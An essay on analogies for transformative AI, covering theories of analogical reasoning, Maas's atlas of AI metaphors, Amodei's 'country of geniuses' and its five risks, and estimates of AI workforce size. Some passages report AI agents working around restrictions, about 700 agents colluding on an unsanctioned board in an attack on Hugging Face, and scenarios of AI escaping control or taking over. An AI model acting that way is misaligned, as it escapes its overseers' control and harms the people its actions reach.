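# Analogies for transformative AI and their effect on forecasts, economics and policy

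## What an analogy claims and how to test it

People often compare advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to something more familiar. Company executives, economists and officials have compared it to a country full of geniuses, a remote worker, electricity, a new species and the atomic bomb. Each comparison creates different expectations. Someone who thinks of AI as electricity will probably expect it to spread through the economy over decades, while someone who thinks of it as a bomb will want to know who may build it. Forecasts, economic models, laws and treaty proposals all draw on such comparisons, and some of their conclusions contradict one another.

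In an analogy, someone compares two things and infers that what is true of one is also true of the other. The familiar thing is the source, and the other (here AI) is the target. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example: AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good; governments regulate cigarettes; so governments should regulate AI. The philosopher Paul Bartha gives the general form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). A source S resembles a target T in certain known respects, and S has a further feature Q, so T also has Q or something similar. In the example, the risk of net harm is the known resemblance and the need for regulation is Q. The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true.

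A metaphor only implies a comparison. Calling AI "the new electricity" is not an argument, but a listener who infers from it that adoption will be slow is arguing by analogy. In *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of AI comparisons, legal scholar Matthijs Maas uses "metaphor" and "analogy" more or less interchangeably because people seem to process the two in similar ways.

Framing, a broader term than analogy, means describing AI in a way that emphasizes some features and responses and hides others. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) gives the example of an AI "race", a word that draws attention to speed and away from safety. Scholars define "frame" in several incompatible ways, and Stone warns that they sometimes attribute effects to frames that have other causes.

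### Explaining, predicting and justifying

*Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* distinguishes three functions of analogy. The didactic function gives an audience a simple picture of something complex, the heuristic function suggests that an object may have an unnoticed property, and the argumentative function supports the belief that it does. For debates about AI, a slightly different division is more useful, between analogies that explain, those that predict and those that justify a policy.

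Analogies used to explain have the lowest standard to meet, because they only need to help the audience understand a theory. Nappo (2021) cites the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's comparison of gas molecules to a swarm of bees as one that illustrates a theory without serving as a basis for inferences about the unknown.

A prediction can turn out false. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) draws on the Industrial Revolution to conclude that AI will probably bring long-run growth and that short-run shocks are "inevitable", though a handful of historical episodes is weak evidence for inevitability. A policy argument usually combines a prediction with a value judgment. Anyone who wants governments to regulate AI because they regulate cigarettes assumes that regulation would reduce the harm and that the reduction would outweigh the drawbacks of regulation.

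Speakers switch between these uses, often without noticing. For example, a researcher may offer an analogy as a teaching aid, and the audience may take it as a forecast, though nobody has argued for one.

### Hesse's sorting and Bartha's two conditions

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, divided analogies into three parts, using terms that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates them by comparing gas molecules to billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the properties that balls and molecules share, such as mass. The negative analogy consists of the properties they do not share, such as color, which molecules lack. The neutral analogy consists of the properties not yet known to be shared or not, such as how they scatter off one another.

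Predictions concern the neutral analogy, the properties that two things are not yet known to share or not share. These predictions can fail even when earlier ones succeeded. Niels Bohr's model of the atom worked well for hydrogen, which has one electron, but when physicists applied it to atoms with more than one, the neutral analogies proved to be negative, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

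Counting similarities and differences is not a reliable way to settle the neutral cases. A counting rule would give the inference some degree of support above zero, which would rise with the number of properties the source and target share and fall with the number that only one of them has. Bartha rejects this rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same color as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments: each thing stands in the relation to itself, the relation runs both ways, and if it holds between A and B and between B and C, it holds between A and C. Swans of the same color gather in groups, and the counting rule would absurdly treat this as slight evidence that congruent line segments do too. The count also depends on who lists the properties, because an advocate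 will notice similarities and a critic will notice differences.

A closer resemblance can even weaken an argument from analogy. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests by analogy that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembles Antarctica more closely today. But cold makes life less likely, so the argument is weaker for present-day Mars than for ancient Mars.

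Hesse therefore required more than resemblance. In the source, the shared features must be causally related to the feature that the argument carries over, and the target must not be known to lack any essential property or causal relation of the source. Physicists had developed the theory of heat conduction by analogy with fluid flow, and for Hesse the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Bartha thinks both requirements are broadly right but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them its color, crooked path and sulfurous smell, and conjectured that pointed metal would attract lightning too. His conjecture was reasonable even though he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to pointed metal.

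Bartha's own account has two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection *within the source* between the shared features and the further feature, such as a cause, a statistical correlation or a mathematical proof. The second, potential for generalization, requires some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no known critical difference that would block it. In his geometric example, the square has the largest area among rectangles with a given perimeter, so one might guess that the cube has the largest volume among boxes with a given surface area. Judging the guess means finding the proof for rectangles, listing its assumptions and checking whether any of them is known to fail in three dimensions, regardless of how alike rectangles and boxes are overall.

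In most comparisons with AI, the connection between the shared features and the inferred result is causal, so the test is whether those features produce that result. The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, "stochastic parrots" that stitch together sequences of words from their training data according to probabilities, with no reference to meaning. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) calls the metaphor literally true in one respect. Training does reward a model for reproducing the statistics of its data, because it minimizes the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives lower probability to the word that actually comes next. Learning by imitation is therefore part of the positive analogy. Many people conclude from the metaphor that a model can only repeat.

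Learning by imitation apparently does not produce that limit in parrots, since children also learn to talk largely by imitating, and they go on to say things they have never heard. Whatever keeps a parrot from answering an unfamiliar question presumably lies in its brain, which a language model does not share. The comparison therefore fails on prior association. A language model might still lack understanding, but someone who thinks so needs a different reason.

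The cigarette argument is harder to judge. Governments regulate tobacco because smoking damages health in ways doctors have thoroughly documented, and they can do so because cigarettes are a uniform product sold through shops, where taxes and age limits can be enforced. The argument's conclusion about AI may well be correct, but "might do more harm than good" leaves out the features that justify tobacco rules and make them work.

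A superficial difference between two things does little to refute an analogy between them. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. Software's lack of hands is therefore an objection to comparing AI with a workforce only if hands produce the result at issue.

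Philosophers disagree about how much a sound analogy can establish. Hesse held that it can sometimes confirm a hypothesis, meaning raise its probability. Bartha replies that the known similarities were already part of the background knowledge, so pointing them out adds no new evidence. On his view, an analogy can justify giving a conclusion a starting probability too large to ignore, but any further support has to come from testing. Franklin seems to have held a similar view, since he ended his list with a call for the experiment.

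### Transformative AI, AGI and general-purpose technologies

Some standard terms for advanced AI contain comparisons. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition specifies the size of the effect by comparison with these revolutions, but not the kind of system that would cause it.

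Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who came across the definition of transformative AI misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution". *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* shows that some writers use the term for a change on the scale of electricity, others for a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and a few for systems already in use. Here it means AI whose effect on society would be at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

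Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all intellectual work as well as people, though definitions vary. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* defines AGI by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effect on the world. Economists sometimes combine the two ideas. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines transformative AI as algorithms that let unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans, which would fully automate labor "if implemented". That condition matters because cost, law or habit could keep people from using a machine that can do every job. AI might also transform a society while still doing some jobs badly.

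A general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine, electricity or the computer, is one that people use across most of the economy and improve over decades. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) traces the idea to the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who in 1995 described such technologies as engines of growth whose impact depends on complementary innovation in many sectors. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) places AI in this class but argues that the usual picture of gradual task replacement no longer holds if AI also does research or exceeds people across the whole range of tasks. This dispute is about Bartha's second condition. People had to invent the machines that ran on electricity, and that took time. An AI capable of research could do part of the inventing itself, so the cause of the delay with electricity might be absent with AI.

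### Maas's atlas of 55 comparisons

Maas's 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI collects 55 ways experts, officials and the public have described AI and groups them under five themes.

| Theme | Some of the comparisons | What one of them brings to policymakers' attention |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | Black box, organism, alien, trick | Black box: opacity and weak accountability |
| How it works | Agent, optimization process, stochastic parrot | Optimization process: systems that pursue the wrong target |
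| How we relate to it | Tool, animal, moral patient, mind child | Animal: protection from abuse, and liability for harm |
| What it is used for | Labor substitute, nuclear weapon, electricity | Labor substitute: retraining and compensation |
| What side effects it has | Pollutant, driver of catastrophic risk | Pollutant of information: the reliability of what people read online |

Comparisons under different themes need not conflict. Someone can think that AI is alien in its workings and will spread as electricity did. Conflicts tend to arise within a theme, as between AI that enhances workers and AI that replaces them. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* describes another conflict, between "black box", which suggests that nobody can understand how the system works, and "organism", which suggests something that scientists can study and explain. The atlas also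 includes framings that are not analogies in the strict sense, such as "driver of legal uncertainty" and "autonomous system", which describe AI directly without comparing it to something familiar.

Maas argues that such language affects technology policy at five stages.

1. Innovation. Engineers in the early 2000s thought of the electric car as a "computer on wheels", and this may have helped keep them interested after General Motors canceled its EV1. In the Soviet Union, philosophers rejected the comparison of man and machine, which held back research on thinking machines; the Academy of Sciences did not recognize the label "AI" until 1987.
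2. The study of impacts. The likeness between software code and legal text drew lawyers into studying what code does socially.
3. The regulatory agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines gained support by stressing the visceral injuries these weapons cause. The same approach worked less well against "killer robots".
4. Policymaking. The US military treated "cyberspace" as a domain of conflict beside land, sea, air and space, which enlarged its role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command.
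5. Legislation and the courts. Judges extend old rules to new technologies by analogy, so opposing parties fight over which analogy applies.

Most of this evidence is historical, so it can't show what would have happened if people had used a different name. The Pentagon, for example, had reasons to want a cyber command regardless of what people called the internet. Experiments can isolate the effect of wording. In the one Maas cites, describing crime as a beast rather than a virus changed how many people favored law-and-order policies, but not which policies the majority preferred.

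### Can a metaphor be wrong?

Maas thinks a metaphor or analogy can be more or less tenuous, and more or less suited to a given set of values or regulatory purpose, but not "wrong". He wants policymakers to ask which features a metaphor highlights, which it obscures, what other metaphors were available, and what each would mean for regulation.

People who call data "the new oil" treat it as a commodity that belongs to whoever extracts it, and they overlook how it came to exist. People who compare it to sunlight treat it as a common resource and play down individual privacy. Neither description is false, and choosing between them is largely a matter of deciding what to care about. The same seems true of many other framings.

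A predictive analogy creates expectations that can turn out to be false. In the nineteenth century, some physicists supposed that atoms emit light much as tuning forks emit sound. For years, this idea led them to search the spectra of the elements for the frequency patterns of a harmonic oscillator. The tuning fork may have been a suitable image for a lecture, but quantum theory later showed that the physicists' expectation was false and that spectra have an entirely different explanation.

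Maas's own text allows for this. He quotes a definition on which an analogy has "a resulting predictive or explanatory effect". He also warns that careless analogies can ascribe to a technology characteristics it does not have, which is an ordinary error. The two positions are consistent if "cannot be wrong" applies to the choice of what to compare AI with, and not to the claims people derive from the comparison. Those claims can be wrong in policy as they can in physics. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" above set thresholds, as though the technology would not advance, but it kept advancing.

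Comparisons with transformative AI are further limited because it does not exist yet, so a large share of its properties fall in the neutral analogy. Thomas Reid faced a similar problem in 1785, when he argued that the planets might be inhabited because they resemble Earth (they orbit the sun, they turn on an axis, and several have moons). John Stuart Mill dismissed the argument because people knew so little else about the planets. The twentieth-century logician Susan Stebbing judged it less harshly because Reid had concluded only that the idea was "not unreasonable". With AI too, this much ignorance weakens a predicted date or growth rate more than it weakens the conclusion that a possibility deserves preparation.

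## A country of geniuses in a datacenter

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He has compared AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" both to predict a rate of scientific progress and to argue that governments should prepare for a danger. He used the phrase in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on what AI could achieve if everything goes right. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 sequel about the risks, repeated the phrase and its definition, and asked what a national security advisor would make of such a country.

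### The definition of powerful AI

Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" instead of AGI, which he finds imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction. He means an AI model, probably similar in form to today's language models, with the following properties.

1. Expert skill. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
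2. Computer access. It can do anything a person working remotely can do with text, audio, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet, and it does these things better than the most capable humans.
3. Autonomy. It can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would.
4. Copies. The computers that trained it can run millions of instances of it.
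5. Speed. It absorbs information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although slow software or the physical world may hold it back.
6. Cooperation. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or join forces as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular work.

The system has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. A system could have some of these properties without the others.

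### The properties in December 2026

The evidence for expert skill is clearest in mathematics. When Amodei wrote the second essay, AI models were only beginning to make progress on unsolved problems. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026). AI can therefore prove unsolved theorems, as the definition requires.

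Forecasting tests judgment on questions whose answers nobody can look up. AI systems took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to AFP (October 2026), in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won the contest before. On a separate set of questions, Ben Wilson (December 2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. A tie doesn't meet a definition that requires AI to be better than the best people. No contest or proof checker can settle whether AI meets that definition in writing novels.

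Models have access to computers, but how well they can use them is less certain. In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. He added that computer use was still too unreliable and that this was holding back deployment.

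The evidence on autonomy is mixed. In the January essay, Amodei cited an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. By December, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That is within Amodei's range of hours to weeks if he means human working time. If he means the model's own time, the test is far harder, because a model working at ten times human speed does ten weeks of human work in a week. Models also do not reliably ask when they are unsure. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and that in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

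AI had reached the required speed for text by 2024, when models could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. Public Knowledge Project's *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, an undated note on the second essay, accepts that AI is fast enough in some domains but not in real-time learning, and lists coordination among copies as a significant obstacle. Agents had at least begun to coordinate by July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. That is still far fewer than the millions Amodei tied to the computing clusters he expected by about 2027.

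In the February interview, Amodei said that the country of geniuses clearly did not exist yet and that everyone in Washington would know if it did. That is natural to expect of a country, because one would be hard to overlook. But the properties in the definition have arrived one at a time and to different degrees, so there may never be a day when everyone agrees that the country exists.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

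Amodei rejects two extreme views of what such a system could achieve. The first is that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days. He replies that building hardware and running experiments take time. The second is that it would add very little, because data and social factors limit the pace of progress. He finds this equally implausible, since he can think of hundreds of problems where a large group of very smart people would speed up progress.

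To find a position between these extremes, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when the other inputs stay the same. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so if it has run out of planes, another pilot doesn't help. Amodei wants people to ask how much a given task would benefit from more intelligence, how soon, and what would run short instead.

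He suggests five limiting factors. The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories and too few measurements to choose among them. Some systems are chaotic, so even an enormous increase in computing power would let someone predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials impose limits that an AI with good values would respect. The fifth limit, the laws of physics, is absolute, but several of the others can loosen over time. For example, an AI might help build a bigger particle accelerator or develop a laboratory method that replaces experiments on live animals.

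Amodei applies this reasoning most fully to biology. Many biologists have doubted that AI can do much for them, arguing that it can analyze data but can't produce more or better data. He replies that they should think of AI as a virtual biologist who designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. Much of his argument depends on this comparison, because a biologist, unlike a data-analysis tool, can collect new data.

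His estimate has three steps.

1. A few broad discoveries drive most of the progress in biology. Examples are CRISPR (a technique for editing genes), genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He estimates that scientists make about one such discovery a year and that together these account for more than half of all progress.
2. With many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill and not luck. Many could have come earlier: scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it for general gene editing. Many are also independent of one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel.
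3. Ten times the usual pace for 5 to 10 years would give 50 to 100 years of progress. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century".

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one. More researchers can run more experiments side by side, but each experiment still takes time, and some have to follow others. He is less worried about clinical trials, which he thinks are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, making their benefits hard to measure. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which worked well, in nine months. His list of expected results includes the elimination of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan, but he says the list follows no rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

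The tenfold figure is a guess, and it may not apply to biology as a whole. If the major discoveries account for exactly half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, ten times as many discoveries would make progress only 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5), for about 28 to 55 years of progress in 5 to 10. Amodei gets the full tenfold increase by assuming that most of the rest of biology follows from these discoveries. CRISPR is also ambiguous evidence, because biologists may have taken 25 years either because nobody had the idea, in which case more geniuses would have helped, or because they first needed cheaper genome sequencing.

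### Fifty million geniuses and five risks

In the 2026 essay, Amodei asks the reader to suppose that a literal country of geniuses appears somewhere in the world around 2027. It has, say, 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and it can take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. The reader, as national security advisor of a major state, has to assess the situation. Amodei thinks the advisor should worry about five things.

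| Risk | Role of the country | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Possibly hostile power | It dominates the world through weapons, cyberattacks, influence or manufacturing |
| Misuse for destruction | Mercenaries | Terrorists use some of the geniuses to cause far more damage, for instance with a biological weapon |
| Misuse for seizing power | Instrument of a dictator or company | Its owner gains decisive power over everyone else |
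| Economic disruption | Peaceful participant in the world economy | Mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth |
| Indirect effects | Source of new technology | Society changes too fast to remain stable |

He expects a competent advisor to call this the most serious national security threat in a century, and possibly ever. He also says that AI may advance much more slowly than he imagines and that some or all of the risks may never materialize. He rejects the view that disaster is inevitable and thinks the odds of avoiding it are good if people act decisively.

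The press dropped some of these qualifications. Fortune ran Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Country of geniuses in a data center* (2026) under a headline stating that every AI cluster "will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners". Amodei had only asked readers to imagine that number, not predicted it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributed to him a "strong belief" that the country would be a reality within a year or two, though he had claimed only a "decent chance" of that. Such a vivid image probably invites simplification, and it may suit Amodei's audience. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi thinks he was writing for people who know the basics but haven't thought much about the subject.

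### What the word "country" adds

All six properties are abilities. The word "country" also suggests that the copies act as one, have interests of their own, govern themselves and compete with other countries. Having the six abilities does not make the copies a political community. A million instances of one model could have them all and spend the day drafting contracts for a million different customers.

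A country can act as one because it has a government, laws and an army, and the copies would have none of these by default. When Amodei discusses terrorism, he imagines individuals and organizations renting the geniuses one or a few at a time, but his warning about a takeover requires many copies to act together. His reason for thinking they might is that AI companies train their models in similar ways and most systems may derive from a few base models, so the methods meant to make them safe could fail in many systems at once. Bartha's test is to identify which feature produces the result. Here it is the copies' common origin, so their resemblance to a nation adds nothing to the argument.

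A country's interests are also a poor guide to an AI model's. People expect a country to want security and influence, whereas an AI model's aims, if it has any, come from its training. Amodei acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect because the geniuses could be anything from completely obedient to alien in their motives. The roles in the table differ for the same reason, since mercenaries and instruments serve someone else's interests.

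Unlike a sovereign country, a datacenter stands on territory someone else controls, depends on chips and electricity that people supply, and belongs to a company subject to a government. Amodei relies on these facts elsewhere in the essay, when he worries that governments might seize datacenters on their soil and when he wants democracies to deny chips to China. An AI system would become sovereign only by escaping human control, and the debate over takeover is about whether it could. Calling it a country from the start makes escape seem more likely than the argument justifies.

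The word "country" also makes AI sound like a foreign rival. Amodei used the same definition in both essays, but in 2024 he asked what the geniuses could discover, and in 2026 he asked what they might do to everyone else. His answers could both be right, but the second question is that of a national security advisor, whose job is to look for threats. In the interview, the rivals were instead ordinary states, and the geniuses were an asset they owned. Patel asked why the United States and China couldn't both have a country of geniuses, and Amodei replied that he wanted democracies to be in the stronger position when the world negotiates rules for AI.

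### Uneven abilities, shared errors and progress beyond genius

Some critics think the image overstates what AI can do. Patel said he still hired people for simple text tasks that ought to suit a language model. The model might do a seven-out-of-ten job, but he couldn't help it improve over several months as he could a human employee. Amodei answered that a model can learn a lot from the material it reads during a task, and that this might replace much of what people learn on the job. He also thought there was a good chance that models would learn continually within a year or two.

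In the 2026 essay, Amodei accepts that AI has different strengths and weaknesses from people, but he thinks the unevenness may not matter because models are improving fairly uniformly. Evidence from later that year partly supports both points. AI solved famous mathematical problems that year but only tied with professional forecasters. However, the forecasters had led by 20 points per question in the spring of 2025, so that weakness shrank quickly.

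Amodei told Patel that the little "fundamental uncertainty" he had left concerned tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like CRISPR. He was almost certain that AI would become able to do them. His remaining doubt still matters for his biology forecast, because the compressed 21st century depends on AI making many discoveries like CRISPR.

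The copies may also make the same errors. Scientists catch one another's mistakes partly because they had different teachers and hold different views. If every copy of a model overlooks the same possibility, another thousand will probably overlook it too, so the marginal return to adding them will be low. Amodei makes a similar point about safety. He doubts that AI systems could keep one another in check, because their training has so much in common. Giving groups of copies different training, as the definition allows, might reduce the number of errors they share.

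Other critics think the image understates what would happen. The definition describes AI that is somewhat better than the best humans, and the forecast for biology covers the 5 to 10 years after such AI arrives. These critics expect the geniuses to design much better AI, better computers and new sources of energy during that time. They also doubt that anyone can rule out ways around the limiting factors.

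Amodei anticipated this objection in 2024. He wrote that AI would probably help create more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people imagine because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit it. He also told readers who found his predictions tame to "touch grass", adding that a tame pace is good because society can absorb only so much change. Society's limited ability to absorb change may be a reason to want slower progress, but it isn't evidence that progress will be slow.

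By 2026 he gave this feedback more weight. He wrote that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, that it might be able to build its own successor within one or two years, and that the leader in AI might then become hard to catch. He also told Patel that models would keep getting smarter beyond the genius level, but that the gains in their value to the world would diminish. Both can be true if intelligence matters more in some fields than in others. A new drug has to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond, while a cyberattack faces fewer physical delays, and even a small advantage can be decisive in a conflict. The comparison with a country doesn't help in judging how far AI could go in building smarter successors, because the geniuses of a human country cannot design more intelligent citizens.

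## Remote workers and copies: how large the AI workforce would be

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would turn from a tool into something like "drop-in remote worker replacements". This framing describes AI as an employee whom a company can hire online and give any computer-based job. The standard is lower than Amodei's, because a remote worker need not outperform anyone. The AI only has to substitute for an employee, so that a manager could give it the whole job with the usual instructions and get work of the usual quality. An average bookkeeper meets this standard, but a system that proves new theorems and loses track of a client's invoices does not.

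A firm that had to rewrite its procedures for the AI, or pay someone to check all its output, would have bought a tool, not a drop-in worker. By Bartha's test, the comparison therefore depends on whatever makes people easy to fit into a firm, which probably includes picking up context nobody wrote down and noticing their own mistakes.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, tested this on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In an earlier trial, AI had failed every task that the researcher Anson Ho took from his own job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested six models, including the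 two newer ones in the title, and none met the standard for an employee. A score of 65% may overstate the labor saved, since somebody has to find and fix what the models got wrong.

AI is further along in replacing people on single tasks. In a 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five said AI now does work they used to hand to a coworker or contractor.

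People who think of AI as employees naturally ask how many there would be. The answer depends mostly on computing power.

### Why training leaves enough computing power for many copies

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. When training ends, its owner can use the same chips to run copies.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a Cold Takes post about whether AI could overpower humanity, Karnofsky made an early estimate of how many copies of an AI could be run. He imagined a system, arriving around 2036, that could do anything a person working remotely could do. He assumed that training it would take 10^30 operations and running it would take 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of work, so the computing power used to train the system could run several hundred million copies for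 a year each. That would be 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

Both of Karnofsky's inputs were guesses about a system nobody had built. Today's language models allow a more direct calculation. They process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while running the finished model takes about two. Chips that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days could therefore process 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days. That is about 5 million tokens per second, enough for about 500,000 copies producing 10 tokens per second each. The model's size doesn't change this result, because the operations needed for training and for running the model both grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

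The result is probably too high, because chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training. It is still close to an earlier estimate, quoted in the 2024 LessWrong post *Counting AGIs*, that OpenAI could have run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at 10 words per second.

### The headcount formula

The same reasoning gives a formula for any stock of chips. To produce one token, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. (Many models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and those are the active ones.) A copy with P active parameters that produces r tokens per second therefore needs 2P × r operations per second. If the chips can perform C operations per second and a share u of that capacity does useful work, the number of copies is

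N = C × u / (2P × r)

Suppose C is 10^21. According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, OpenAI had 480,000 H100-equivalent chips for running models in 2025, and 10^21 is roughly their combined peak capacity at the low numerical precision common for that use. The first row of the table assumes that the model has a trillion active parameters and that 30% of capacity is useful. Each other row changes one input.

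| C | u | P | r | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.3 | 10^12 | 10 | 15 million |
| 10^21 | 0.3 | 10^12 | 100 | 1.5 million |
| 10^21 | 0.05 | 10^12 | 10 | 2.5 million |
| 10^21 | 0.3 | 10^11 | 10 | 150 million |

Epoch AI put u between 5% and 30%, so the efficiency in the first row is high, which raises the workforce estimate. The model size is also high, which lowers the estimate, since the same researchers thought GPT-5 had only 50 to 300 billion active parameters. Reasonable choices of u and P can change the answer more than tenfold.

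Epoch AI estimated that people think at about 380 words per minute, or roughly 8 tokens per second. A copy therefore runs at about human speed when r is 10 tokens per second, and about ten times as fast when r is 100.

In the first two rows, the chips produce 150 million tokens per second in total. Their owner can divide that output among 15 million copies at human speed or 1.5 million at ten times human speed. Claiming 15 million copies at ten times human speed would count the same chips twice. Amodei combines millions of copies with 10 to 100 times human speed, which is possible with enough chips, but his 50 million geniuses at ten times human speed would need about 33 times the computing power in this example. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also gives a number and a speed together. It projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking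 speed on 6% of its computing power.

In practice, running copies faster reduces their number by more than the formula implies. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it saves time by reading them once for many copies. When there are fewer, faster copies, fewer share each reading, so u falls. Long tasks lower u further, because the chip also has to keep rereading what each copy has already processed.

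### Recent estimates

The number of running copies may overstate the number of workers, because an AI may need more tokens than a person to do the same job. In October 2025, Epoch AI compared two ways of estimating the number of workers. The first divided the roughly 19 trillion tokens that OpenAI's models were producing each day by the 240,000 or so that a person gets through in eight hours of thinking, which gives 80 million workers. The second used the number of tokens GPT-5 typically needed for software tasks that take a person an hour. That was between 100,000 and a million, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and it covered only tasks that AI could already do.

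A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the whole industry could run, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production, to estimate the number of chips for 2025 through 2027. They then multiplied that number by how many agents each chip could run. They estimated that the chips could run 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. Since agents work nights and weekends, they would supply the hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

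These are upper limits, because companies also need chips for training and experiments and may not finish their datacenters on time. If only a fifth of the hardware ran agents, a share Li and Bye use to estimate revenue, the most capable models would supply as many working hours as roughly 30 to 140 million employees, which is still comparable to the American knowledge workforce.

No single company would control all of these agents. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A company whose AI could replace remote workers could afford to rent much more, unless rivals or governments kept the chips for themselves.

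The number of agents that could be run is also growing faster than the stock of chips. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that raw computing power grew 2.6-fold over the same period, so each unit of it could support almost 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Li and Bye warn that supply could exceed demand, although Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reported in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

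### Copies and colleagues

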